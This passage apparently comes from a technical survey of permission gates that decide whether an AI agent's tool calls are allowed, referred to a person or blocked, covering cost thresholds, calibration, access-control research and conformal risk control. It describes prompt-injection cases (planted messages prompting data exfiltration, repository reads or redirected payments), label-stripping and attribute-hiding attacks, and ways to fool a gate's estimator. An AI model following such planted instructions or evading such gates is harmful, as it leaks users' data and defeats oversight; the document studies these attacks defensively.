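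Operators rarely know these costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes this a central objection to cost-based methods. But the rule uses only the ratios $a/L$ and $a/B$, which are easier to judge than amounts of money. An operator can decide how many interruptions are worth accepting to prevent one leaked contact list. If the answer is 1,000, the lower threshold is 0.1%. If the right answer was 2,000, the gate makes the wrong choice only when the probability is between 0.05% and 0.1%.

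The harm from a false block, $B$, needs the same attention. If the agent can easily finish the task another way, $B$ may be smaller than $a$, in which case the gate should choose between allowing and blocking without asking anyone. If blocking would stop an urgent repair, $B$ may be so large that the gate should ask even when the action is probably unauthorized.

### When the stated probability is wrong

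Suppose the gate estimates a 0.1% chance that a contact-file email is unauthorized, but 2% of emails with that score are actually unauthorized. The gate allows the email because its score is at the lower threshold.

| Decision | Expected cost at the stated 0.1% | Expected cost at the true 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Block | 9.99 | 9.8 |

The gate has selected the option with the greatest loss. Over 1,000 such emails, the operator expects one leak but gets about 20, for a total loss of 20,000. Asking about every email would have limited the loss to 1,000.

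An error of this size would be harmless elsewhere in the range. If the gate estimates 30% and the true probability is 60%, it asks for approval either way. A good average calibration score can therefore hide the errors that matter. Suppose that, of all calls the gate puts at 0.1%, 95% are file reads, none of them unauthorized, and 5% are emails, 2% of them unauthorized. The overall rate is 0.1%, so the gate looks perfectly calibrated, but it understates the risk for emails by a factor of 20. Operators need to check calibration separately for each type of action, near that action's thresholds.

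This problem also affects Chow's original rule. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed using separate thresholds for different classes. A gate's operator can similarly measure how often calls with each score turn out to be unauthorized, and use that rate instead of the score. In the email example, a score of 0.1% would then count as 2%, and the gate would ask.

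To be 95% confident that the true rate of unauthorized emails is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 independent, correctly labeled emails with no unauthorized ones among them. For the payment threshold, the operator would need about 150,000. Rounded scores are also a problem, because a model that never outputs a probability below 1% would send every contact-file email to a person.

### Two kinds of even chance

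A probability of 50% can mean that the gate hasn't looked up a decisive fact, or that there is nothing to look up. In one case, half of all client files are confidential and the gate hasn't checked this file's classification. In another, permission depends on what the client agreed to in an unrecorded phone call, and only the account manager knows what that was. Under the rule, the gate asks in both cases, but in the first one a database query would take less effort.

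The gate can treat a lookup as a fourth option. If the lookup costs $k$ and changes the probability to $p'$, its expected cost is

$$k+\mathbb{E}\big[\min(p'L,\,(1-p')B,\,a)\big].$$

The gate averages the loss over the query's possible results, using the decision with the lowest expected loss after each one. If the query adds a loss of 0.05 and settles the matter, the total is 0.05, compared with 1 for asking a person. For the phone call, no query changes the probability, so querying first brings the total to 1.05 and the gate should ask a person immediately. This comparison requires knowing how much the query could change $p$, which can't be determined from the current value of $p$. The gate also needs permission to run the query.

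Earlier access-control systems addressed the related problem of how much evidence supports the probability. In *Risk Models for Trust-Based Access Control (TBAC)*, Dimmock, Bacon and colleagues describe a system that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, but lets the policy's author require a minimum amount of information before it acts. If it has too little information, the system tries another action or falls back on a default. They applied the model to a spam filter that combined reports from many users and ignored those from users with too short a track record.

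Molloy, Dickens and colleagues (2011), in *Risk-Based Access Control Decisions under Uncertainty*, replaced the single probability with a beta distribution, a curve showing which probabilities are plausible given a count of past successes and failures. A classifier with 990 correct approvals and 10 wrong ones has the same estimated error rate, 1%, as one with 99 correct and 1 wrong. To be cautious, their method estimates possible damage using the average of the worst 5% of plausible error rates, which is about 1.8% for the longer record and 4% for the shorter. With $L=1000$, the expected losses are about 18 and 40. If asking meant a loss of 25, and a wrong refusal a much larger one, the gate would accept approvals from the classifier with the longer record and ask about the other's.

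Neither method determines whether a lookup would help. Even if thousands of past cases show that half of client files are confidential, a gate may still be able to find out whether the next file is confidential by checking its label.

### Risk-adaptive access control

Security researchers began quantifying the risk of access decisions long before AI agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The report proposed requiring intelligence staff to spend risk tokens to access documents. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document electronically for a day, and riskier kinds of access would require more tokens.

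Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, turned this into a method for computing decisions. They developed it because strict rules kept people from information they needed, so organizations improvised exceptions that nobody added up. Their system calculates risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value. It allows requests whose risk is below a "soft boundary" and denies those above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it can allow access with precautions, such as closer auditing or a deduction from the user's risk budget.

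The probability in this system combines two ways that information can leak. A person might give in to temptation, which becomes more likely as the document's sensitivity rises relative to the person's clearance, or might leak something by accident. If these have probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, the combined probability is $P_1+P_2-P_1P_2$. Cheng and colleagues admit that the inputs are guesses, but argue that conventional access rules are also guesses that are not acknowledged as such.

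Their risk scale has no equivalent of $B$, the loss from refusing a legitimate request. Users weigh the benefit of access themselves when they decide whether to spend part of a limited risk budget on it. In one of their examples, a hedge fund manager occasionally needs detailed research on a particular stock. Permanent access to all the research would be dangerous, but the manager couldn't do the job without any access. With a risk budget, the manager can spend some of it on the details when they seem worth it.

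Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, went further and let employees buy and sell risk tokens. In their simulations, this market produced more benefit for a given amount of risk than having management distribute the tokens in advance. They also argued that the supply of tokens limits total risk even when the risk estimates are wrong. That is true only of risk as the system measures it. If the system underestimates the probability of a leak by a factor of 20, as in the email example, the true expected damage can be 20 times the intended limit. Clark, Tapiador and colleagues (2010), in *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, partly addressed this weakness by allowing for sensitivity labels that are uncertain or change over time.

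The 2011 system by Molloy and colleagues, which introduced the beta distributions described above, comes closest to the expected-cost rule. A local classifier can allow a request, deny it, or defer to a central server that is always right. A correct approval brings a gain $g$, a wrong approval causes damage $d_A$, a wrong denial causes damage $d_D$, and contacting the server carries a penalty $c$. In the earlier notation, $L=d_A$, $a=c$ and $B=g+d_D$, so $B$ includes both the benefit lost through a wrong denial and any further harm the denial causes.

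Molloy and colleagues tested the system on simulated requests under a real corporate policy covering 852 users and 881 permissions. In a "military" scenario, contacting the server counted as a loss of one unit, a wrong approval or wrong denial as a loss of four, and a correct approval as a gain of two. The basic rule would then defer when $p$ is between 25% and 83%. In a "financial" scenario, which penalized wrong approvals more heavily, the range would be 2.5% to 75%. The experiments used the more cautious version based on beta distributions. In the military scenario, it cut queries to the server by up to 75% and achieved almost twice the net benefit of the alternatives. A version that accepted every prediction regardless of uncertainty did badly because of a few wrong approvals.

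These results probably overstate what a similar gate could do for an AI agent. The central policy contained a correct answer for every request, which the classifier could learn from. When an agent acts on a vague request, there may be no written answer to learn from.

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for the permissions they hold and showing the price to the model that plans the task. Write access has a higher price than read access, and the price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as being able to read untrusted content, hold private data and send information out. An agent can consider a price before every action without getting tired, but it has no career to give it a reason to stay within budget, so separate software has to enforce the limit. In their illustrative simulation, an attacker's planted instruction gets an agent to read eight private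 code repositories before the budget runs out, and the fixed ban on the forbidden combination stops the agent from publishing the code. They therefore recommend that permissions whose misuse is irreversible be forbidden outright or require approval for each use.

### A language model as the risk judge

In the 2025 Cisco proposal, Fleming and colleagues apply risk-adaptive access control to tasks that no one has written a policy for. They start from task-based access control, which grants the permissions for a task and withdraws them when the task ends. The conventional version looks up each task in a database. In their version, a language model reads the agent's goal, a list of tools with risk scores, and general principles such as preferring read-only access. It then writes a policy listing the tools and operations the agent may use.

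The model attaches a risk score $R$ and an uncertainty score $v$ to the policy. If either exceeds its threshold, a security officer reviews the request. Otherwise, the system automatically issues a temporary credential. $R$ combines the scores of the tools in the policy, for example by taking the highest. Fleming and colleagues suggest estimating $v$ from disagreement between repeated runs or between models, although in their step-by-step procedure the model only reflects on how complex and novel the request is.

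The paper's two worked cases, a security incident and a sales summary, use thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. In the incident, the agent wants to isolate a compromised database, copy its outbound traffic for analysis and restore a replacement from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 and restoring the database has a score of 7.0, so $R$ is 9.5. With $v$ at 0.75, $R$ and $v$ both exceed their thresholds, and the officer approves a credential that lasts about ten minutes. In the sales case, the agent wants to count the day's leads and post the total to a Slack channel. The tools' scores are 3.0 and 2.0 and $v$ is 0.10, so $R$ and $v$ are both well below their thresholds. Both cases are hypothetical, with assigned scores, and the paper reports no experiment.

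The expected-cost rule can produce the same decisions if we treat $v$ as the probability that the policy permits something unauthorized, which is a generous assumption. The rule would approve the sales request if a mistake would do less harm than ten interruptions. It would send the incident plan to a person, because a mistake could be serious and refusing could leave a compromised database exposed.

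The two approaches differ most when both scores fall just short of their thresholds, because Fleming and colleagues' rule checks each score separately, while expected loss depends on their product. Suppose an agent asks only to restore the database, with a risk of 7.0, and the model outputs an uncertainty of 0.55. Fleming and colleagues' rule would approve this automatically, even though the policy is more likely than not to be wrong. The expected-cost rule would approve it without asking only if $0.55L<a$, meaning that the harm from wrongly overwriting a database is less than about 1.8 times the burden of asking the officer.

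Their rule can also refer too many actions to a person, such as a harmless draft with an uncertainty of 0.7 or a firewall change that was almost certainly authorized. The firewall referral is easier to defend, because the fixed risk threshold still works when the model is overconfident. In the earlier email example, a high risk score would have sent the email to a person however low the stated probability was. But the rule has no option to block, so even a request that is almost certainly unauthorized takes up an officer's time.

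A better version would keep the fixed risk threshold for irreversible actions. For everything else, it would ask when $vL>a$, once $v$ has been calibrated against real outcomes. It would also block requests when the probability is high enough. Ordinary software should look up the tools' risk scores and combine them, since a language model isn't needed for that arithmetic and a planted instruction could influence its answer.

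## Gating on a set of possible contexts

To set a threshold on a probability, the operator has to estimate how bad each kind of error would be and needs an estimator that is accurate at very small probabilities. A gate can sometimes avoid both requirements by listing the contexts it cannot rule out and applying the policy to each one. If the policy gives the same verdict in all of them, the gate can act on it without determining which context is the true one.

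### Checking every remaining context

Let $C$ be the context set, and let $\pi(a,c)$ again be the policy's verdict on action $a$ in context $c$. The gate works out which verdicts are still possible:

$$V(a)=\{\pi(a,c): c\in C\}.$$

If $V(a)$ contains only "permit", the gate allows the action. If it contains only "forbid", the gate blocks it. If it contains both, the gate gathers more evidence or asks a person. This is the all-contexts rule, and in the contact-file example it works as follows:

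| Established | Unknown | Possible verdicts | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine message, internal file | Requester's role | Permit | Allows the email |
| Genuine message, confidential file | Requester's role | Permit or forbid | Asks about the role |
| Genuine message, employee | File's sensitivity | Permit | Allows the email |
| Internal file, employee | Message's source | Permit or forbid | Checks the source |
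| Planted message | Role and sensitivity | Forbid | Blocks the email |

When the file is internal and the message is genuine, the requester's role doesn't matter, because employees and contractors may both send internal files. When the file is confidential, permission depends on the role, so the gate should check only the role.

If the gate starts with no facts, it should still check the message's source first. If the message is genuine, either of the other facts may be enough, because an employee may send any client file and anyone may send an internal one. The gate can start with whichever fact is easier to look up, and it needs the other only if the first answer is unfavorable.

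Other systems that act on sets often use the set's size to decide what to do. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several language models debate a question, and the system acts alone only if a single answer remains. The image search system in *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) commits to a result when the set is small and otherwise asks the most informative question it can find. Size is a poor guide for permissions. The first row of the table has two possible contexts, but there is no reason to interrupt anyone. The most useful question separates contexts where the action is permitted from those where it is forbidden, even if another question would eliminate more contexts.

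Telling an agent which facts to establish can help it considerably, even if nobody tells it what those facts are in the case at hand. Zhao and Lin gave four models a checklist of the conditions to confirm before acting. On tasks where the agent needed authorization even to read a record, the checklist raised every model's success rate to between 97.2% and 100% and removed nearly all of the premature reads. The gains ranged from 13.9 to 66.7 percentage points, but with just 24 tasks in the whole suite, only the largest gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

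A gate can enforce such a checklist in software. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the runtime blocks every call that would change data until a checking model finds that the call meets all of the policy's prerequisites. The model may rely only on facts that tools have confirmed and, where the policy requires it, the user's consent. Its instructions also forbid adding prerequisites, which should prevent some of the false blocks that occur when a model judges something sensitive on vague grounds.

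### Missing facts in access control

Access-control researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents, because a request may arrive without all the facts the policy needs. *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) gives the example of a university where faculty members may assign grades, students may not, and anyone who isn't on the faculty may enroll in courses. A student asks to enroll, but the request omits whether the student is also on the faculty. Software that treats a missing fact as false will grant the request, even if the fact is missing only because nobody checked.

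They proposed a safety condition: the system should grant an incomplete request only if it would grant the complete one. Suppose that request $q'$ contains all the facts in $q$ and possibly more, and that refusing ranks below granting. A policy's decisions $D$ are then safe if

$$q\sqsubseteq q' \;\Rightarrow\; D(q)\le D(q').$$

The all-contexts rule satisfies this as long as the true context is in $C$. If every context in $C$ permits the action, the true one does too. Further facts only remove contexts from $C$, so they cannot turn a permission into a refusal.

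The condition protects against omissions but not against false statements. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi describe this as the difference between requests that only have to "tell no lies" and requests that must also tell "the whole truth". A planted message is a lie, so a gate has to keep the planted contexts in its set until it has good evidence against them. They also suggest letting the policy determine which facts to collect. The system starts with the facts it has and requests others only when a decision requires them, much as the contact-file gate checks only the role.

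XACML, a standard language for writing access policies, has a result called "indeterminate" for cases where an error prevents normal evaluation. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) criticizes XACML for using the same result in a different situation, when one of its methods for combining policies fails to reach a decision. In *PTaCL* (2012), Crampton and Morisset designed a policy language that returns a set of decisions instead. If a missing fact leaves it unclear whether a rule applies, PTaCL evaluates the policy both ways and returns every decision that could result. The system should then grant access only if "allow" is the only decision in the set.

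Crampton and Morisset needed this caution because users may leave facts out on purpose. In their example, a company lets its employees read confidential files unless they also work for its direct competitor. Someone who works for both should be refused, but would qualify for access if they can withhold the record of their second job. They called this an attribute-hiding attack.

AI agents give attackers new ways to remove the labels a gate relies on. An attacker might get the agent to copy a client list into a summary that lacks the "confidential" label, or to forward a message without the header that identifies its outside author. If the gate treats an unlabeled file as internal, removing the label is enough to gain access. Under the all-contexts rule, the gate permits an action only if it would be permitted in every possible context. Removing a label then puts the confidential contexts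 back into the set, so the attacker gains nothing.

PTaCL's sets of decisions do not stop every such attack. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) describes an organization in which nobody may review a document submitted by someone of the same nationality. For a document submitted by an Austrian, one policy refuses Austrians and allows everyone else. This policy refuses a person with both French and Austrian nationality, but that person can get access by hiding their Austrian nationality. PTaCL then returns "allow" as the only possible decision, because the request lists a nationality and PTaCL does not account for the possibility of another.

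A second policy allows French nationals and refuses everyone else. Hiding a nationality never helps under this policy, because access requires showing French nationality. But the policy lets the dual national review the Austrian's document, which the organization wanted to prevent. A policy can therefore resist attribute hiding and still be wrong. Griesmayer and Morisset built a tool that searches for a successful hiding attack on a policy and, if it finds none, tries to prove that none exists.

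*On missing attributes in access control* (2015) showed more generally that the set of decisions PTaCL or XACML returns may not match the outcomes that are actually possible. The set can omit a possible refusal, as in the nationality example. It can also include an impossible decision. Suppose one rule permits employees, another permits contractors, and everyone is one or the other. If the role is missing and the software considers each rule separately, it will include the case in which neither rule applies, although no requester fits it.

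The 2015 paper's solution was to treat the retrieval of facts as uncertain and evaluate the policy on the requests that could result. Its probabilistic version assigns a probability to each possible retrieval result and calculates the probability of each decision. A calculation of this kind gave the 49% probability of "permit" for the contractor's request. A gate that uses these probabilities again needs a threshold and an estimate of how harmful each kind of error would be. *Handling Incomplete Information in Policy Evaluation using Attribute Similarity* describes a later probabilistic method that reaches a decision from the available facts and how closely they relate to the missing ones.

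Checking every possible completion can take too much computation. If there are 200 nationalities and a person may hold any combination of them, a request that lists one nationality has $2^{199}$ possible completions. If nobody can hold more than three, there are only 19,901. *Efficient extended ABAC evaluation* (Morisset, Willemse and Zannone, 2018) uses such constraints, together with a compact way of storing a policy's decisions, to analyze in seconds two real policies that a naive implementation could not have handled.

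These methods all assume that the facts in the request are correct. *On Attribute Retrieval in ABAC* (Morisset, Ravidas and Zannone, 2020) points out that a sensor or an outside service can supply a wrong value, and estimates how often a policy will reach the correct decision given the error rates of its sources. A language model that reads a file and labels it "internal" is one such source. If the gate removes the confidential contexts because of a wrong label, the all-contexts rule can permit an action that should be blocked for a confidential file.

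### Building the set from labeled cases

When a model supplies the evidence, the gate needs a principled way to decide which contexts it may remove. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this using past cases whose true contexts are known. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) sets out the standard recipe, which for a gate would be:

1. Collect $n$ past requests and have people label the true context of each.
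2. Run the estimator on each request and record the score $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the true context. A high score means that the estimator was badly wrong.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. For a new request, put every context with $1-p\le\hat q$ in the set.

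With 99 labeled requests and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new request contains every context to which the estimator gives a probability of at least 15%. For the contractor, the probabilities are 49% for an internal file and a genuine message, 21% for an internal file and a planted message, 21% for a confidential file and a genuine message, and 9% for a confidential file and a planted message. The set therefore contains the first three contexts. Only the first permits the email, so the gate has to investigate further.

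The resulting set has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, meaning it contains the true context with at least that probability. This is because, if the past and future requests are exchangeable, the new request's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among the old and new scores together. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and in those cases the true context is in the set.

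The method works even if the estimator is not calibrated. A bad estimator gives many true contexts low probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. With $\alpha=5\%$, the method needs at least 19 cases. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list and every context has to stay in the set. The method also needs exchangeability, which an attacker can destroy by studying the gate and writing messages that the estimator gives a very low probability of being planted.

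An attested fact can shrink the set further without reducing coverage. If the login shows that the requester is a contractor, the gate can remove all the employee contexts, since none of them is the true one. Rerunning the estimator on more text to build a new set is riskier. If the gate does this three times and allows the action as soon as one set is unanimous, the probability of an error can be as high as 15%.

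### The worst-case rule and its guarantee

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, studied how to choose an action when a set with known coverage is the only information available. Their rule finds the worst outcome of each action over the set and picks the action whose worst outcome is best:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\min_{c\in C}u(a,c),$$

where $u(a,c)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in context $c$. They proved that for $\alpha<0.5$, no other rule gives a better guarantee across all the data distributions that are consistent with the coverage. This applies to a risk-averse decision maker, who wants to be sure of a certain result with probability $1-\alpha$. For someone who wants the best average result, calibrated probabilities are the right input.

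The all-contexts rule is a special case of the worst-case rule. In the notation of the expected-cost rule, allowing an action has a worst-case loss of $L$ if any context in the set forbids it, and zero otherwise. Blocking has a worst-case loss of $B$ if any context permits the action, and zero otherwise. Asking always has a loss of $a$. If $a is smaller than both $L$ and $B$, the worst-case rule allows the action when every context permits it, blocks it when every context forbids it, and asks otherwise. The operator doesn't need to estimate how much smaller $a$ is. If $B$ is smaller than $a$, the gate should block mixed cases instead.

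Coverage limits how often this gate allows a forbidden action. Let $c^*$ be the true context, and suppose that the gate allows an action only if every context in $C$ permits it. If $c^*$ is in $C$, then $c^*$ permits the action and the gate is right. A wrong permission can therefore happen only when $c^*$ is missing from $C$, so

$$P(\text{the gate allows the action and the policy forbids it})\le P(c^*\notin C)\le\alpha.$$

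This is a probability over all requests, including those the gate blocks or sends to a person. An operator usually wants to know one of two other things: what share of the allowed actions are forbidden, and what share of the forbidden actions get through. Dividing by the size of each group gives

$$P(\text{forbidden}\mid\text{allowed})\le\frac{\alpha}{P(\text{allowed})},\qquad P(\text{allowed}\mid\text{forbidden})\le\frac{\alpha}{P(\text{forbidden})}.$$

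Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and $\alpha$ is 5%. On average, up to 50 of the sets may lack the true context. If the gate allows only 200 of the calls, all 50 errors could be among those 200, and a quarter of the allowed actions would be wrong. If only 1% of the calls are forbidden, a gate that allows every call would miss all ten forbidden ones, a miss rate of 100%, and still satisfy the 5% guarantee. The second ratio is then 5, which doesn't limit the miss rate because a probability can't exceed 1.

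Lowering $\alpha$ helps, but it takes more data. If 1% of calls are forbidden, an $\alpha$ of 0.1% limits the miss rate to 10%, and the gate needs at least 999 labeled cases before it can remove any context. Calibrating the threshold on forbidden cases alone is more direct. If the sets contain the true context in 95% of those cases, the miss rate is at most 5%, however rare forbidden calls are. The operator then needs enough labeled examples of forbidden actions, which may be difficult to find if the agent seldom attempts them. A related method, conformal risk control, sets the threshold according to the error rate itself.

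*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of allowed actions that are wrong. It develops sets that have the required coverage within each group of cases that receive the same action. With $\alpha=5\%$, at most 5% of the actions a gate allows would actually be forbidden. This is difficult because changing the sets also changes which actions the gate allows. The method handles this by calibrating a separate threshold for each action.

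They tested it on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible responses. At $\alpha=5\%$, it was the only method tested that achieved the required coverage for every response. The ordinary methods had too much coverage for some responses and too little for others, and they never chose quarantine, which the new method chose in 2.72% of cases. A gate could have the same problem if its errors are concentrated in its "allow" decisions, even when its average error rate is acceptable.

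Even this guarantee holds only on average across many different requests. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) distinguishes coverage for each observation from average coverage, and conformal prediction provides only average coverage. Kiyani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can use a finite sample to guarantee full coverage for every individual input. Average coverage of 95% could therefore consist of 99% for routine messages and much less for messages from new suppliers. An operator can calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, such as new suppliers, if each group has enough labeled cases.

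Building a separate set for each fact weakens the guarantee. Suppose the gate has one set for the requester's role, another for the file's sensitivity and a third for the message's source, each with 95% coverage. If the three errors never coincide, at least one set is wrong in 15% of cases, so joint coverage is 85%. If the errors are independent, it is 85.7%. To guarantee 95% overall, each set needs coverage of about 98.3%. The gate could also build a single set over the eight complete contexts, as in the recipe above. Using attested facts where possible is better still, since a role verified by login uses none of the permitted error.

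### Empty and overly wide sets

The set can be empty when an estimator that performs well on routine cases is given an unclear one. Suppose the estimator usually gives the true context a high probability, so the threshold $\hat q$ is only 0.3. A context then needs a probability of at least 70% to enter the set. The most likely context for the contractor's request has a probability of 49%, so the set is empty.

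In logic, any statement about all the members of an empty set is true, so "every context permits this action" and "every context forbids it" are both true when the set of contexts is empty. Python follows this rule, for instance, and its `all` returns `True` for an empty list. A program that tests for unanimous permission first will therefore allow the email. The same convention appears in decision theory. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) defines the worst outcome over an empty set as the highest possible value, which makes an action with an empty set look as good as any action could be.

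The coverage guarantee allows empty sets, because it counts them among the tolerated 5% of errors. The gate therefore has to check for an empty set before it applies the rule. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends sets of medical treatments. It treats an empty set as a full referral to the decision maker and replaces it with the set of all options. A gate can do the same with contexts. Adding contexts never lowers coverage, and the all-contexts rule will then usually send the request to a person. A set can also become empty when attested facts rule out every context the estimator considered likely. In that case the estimator was wrong about the request, so the gate should ignore its probabilities and keep every context that the attested facts allow.

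Sets that are too wide cause the opposite problem. In the X-ray experiment, Zhu and colleagues' sets contained an average of 3.37 of the four diagnoses, and the best ordinary method's sets contained 3.25. Sets this wide can still be useful if all their members lead to the same action. In permission decisions they often won't, because the email is forbidden if a message was planted, whatever the other facts are. Unless the gate can rule out a planted message, every set will include a context in which the email is forbidden, and the agent will ask about every email.

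A gate can simplify the problem by predicting the verdict, "permitted" or "forbidden", instead of the context. The estimator then doesn't have to distinguish contexts that lead to the same verdict. But a set containing both verdicts doesn't identify the missing fact, so the gate can ask only whether the email is authorized. A gate that predicts contexts might instead ask about the requester's role or look it up.

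### Sets compared with probabilities

The all-contexts rule needs very little information about how bad each kind of error would be, but it ignores most of the information in the probabilities. It gives equal weight to every context in the set and no weight to those outside it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a conformal set gives no quantitative assessment of risk.

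The all-contexts rule can be too permissive or too cautious. Suppose a verified employee asks to send a confidential client file, and the only doubt is whether the message is planted. With the earlier threshold, a context enters the set only if its probability is at least 15%. If the chance of a planted message is 10%, the gate leaves that context out and lets the agent send the file. Using the earlier assumption that a leak is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, sending has an expected loss of 100, compared with 1 for asking. If the chance is 20% and the agent is only saving a draft, the gate makes it ask first, although saving the draft without asking has an expected loss of 0.1.

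*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses the first mistake with a rule that also considers outcomes outside the set if they could be catastrophic. With $\alpha=5\%$, contexts outside the set could have a combined probability of 5%. For the client file, that could mean an expected loss of 50, so such a rule would ask before sending it. When $\alpha$ is zero, nothing lies outside the set and the rule matches the ordinary worst-case rule. The operator must estimate $L$ to use the new rule, which gives up part of the advantage of not having to estimate losses.

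Sets work best when the gate removes contexts using attested facts, because it then needs neither $\alpha$ nor a model's probabilities. A practical gate can start with every context, remove those that logins, source labels and file records rule out, and apply the all-contexts rule to the rest. If the verdicts agree, it can act immediately. Otherwise, it can use probabilities and consequences to decide whether to look up another fact, ask a person or block the action.

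## Holding wrong permissions to an error budget

Coverage limits wrong permissions only indirectly, because a context set can miss the true context and still lead to the right decision. An operator can instead set an error budget, the highest rate of wrongly allowed actions they will accept, and use conformal risk control to calibrate the gate to that rate directly. This method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but the operator has to decide what counts as an error. A gate can also meet its budget on average while failing badly on the few details that matter most.

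### The loosest threshold within a budget

Suppose a gate gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1 and allows the action if the score is at most $\tau$. The operator has $n$ past actions, each with a score and a label that records whether it was authorized. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if the gate would wrongly allow action $i$ at threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that, for a gate with budget $\alpha$, picks the largest candidate threshold whose corrected error rate stays within the budget:

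$$\hat\tau=\max\left\{\tau:\ \frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\}.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen action as a wrong permission. If the operator already knew that action's label, they could choose the loosest threshold with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ over all $n+1$ actions. When the actions are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its chance of being a wrong permission at that threshold is at most $\alpha$. Because the operator doesn't know the label and counts the action as an error, the real threshold is at least as strict. A stricter threshold never adds wrong permissions, so the same bound holds.

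Suppose a gate is calibrated on 99 labeled emails, 12 of which are unauthorized, and the five lowest scores among those 12 are 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.63. With a 5% error budget, the threshold may let through four of the unauthorized emails, because $(4+1)/100=5\%$. The gate can therefore allow every email that scores below 0.63.

| Budget | Unauthorized emails the threshold may let through | Scores the gate allows |
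|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | Below 0.63 |
| 2% | 1 | Below 0.35 |
| 1% | 0 | Below 0.22 |
| 0.5% | No threshold qualifies | None |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the rule gives ordinary conformal prediction when it counts an error each time a prediction set misses the true answer. Like coverage, the budget applies to all proposed actions, including those the gate blocks.

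The rule also requires that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss on any case. Wrong permissions meet this condition, but a loss that combines wrong permissions and false blocks does not, because loosening the threshold removes false blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition the true loss can exceed the budget by almost any amount. One fix is to assign each case the largest loss it would have at the chosen threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that this can inflate the loss of individual cases, which would make a gate stricter than necessary.

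The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a medical image model to miss at most 10% of the tissue it was looking for. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% on many of the splits.

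### CORA: a budget for whole actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed action, given the user's goal, the current screen and the recent history. If the score is below the calibrated threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or aborting. Both models take the user's original goal as fixed and treat text on the screen only as evidence, which makes it harder for a planted pop-up to change the task.

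With a 5% budget and 1,075 held-out steps, the rule set a threshold of 0.952. About 90% of the actions ran, and harmful actions that ran made up 2.42% of all steps. When Feng and colleagues stopped fixing the user's goal, the rule had to lower the threshold to 0.378, and the share of steps with harmful actions that ran still rose to 4.19%. Keeping the goal separate from the screen text made the scores more informative, so the gate could allow more actions within the same budget.

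Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those that CORA stops. The difference is small here, since harmful actions were about 2.7% of those that ran.

Another of their experiments exceeded the error budget. When they tested the Diagnostician's effect at the same threshold of 0.952, 93.3% of actions ran and harm reached 5.67%. The likely reason is that the Diagnostician let some rejected actions go ahead, which the calibration had not counted. If a second model or a person can reverse a block, the operator has to include those reversals in the loss.

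The evidence that CORA reduces harm is mixed. On 150 harmful phone tasks, 4.37% of CORA's steps were harmful and carried out, compared with 3.58% for an AutoGLM phone agent without CORA. But that agent carried out only 44% of its steps, compared with 80% for CORA. Among the steps carried out, a smaller share were harmful with CORA (5.34%) than without it (6.42%).

### How a single budget hides rare errors

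A tap is a single choice, but a tool call has several arguments, and some are much riskier than others. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice. The agent has to read the amount from an email, but hidden text in the email redirects the payment to a new account. Untrusted text can legitimately influence some arguments, such as the body of a reply, but it should never determine the account.

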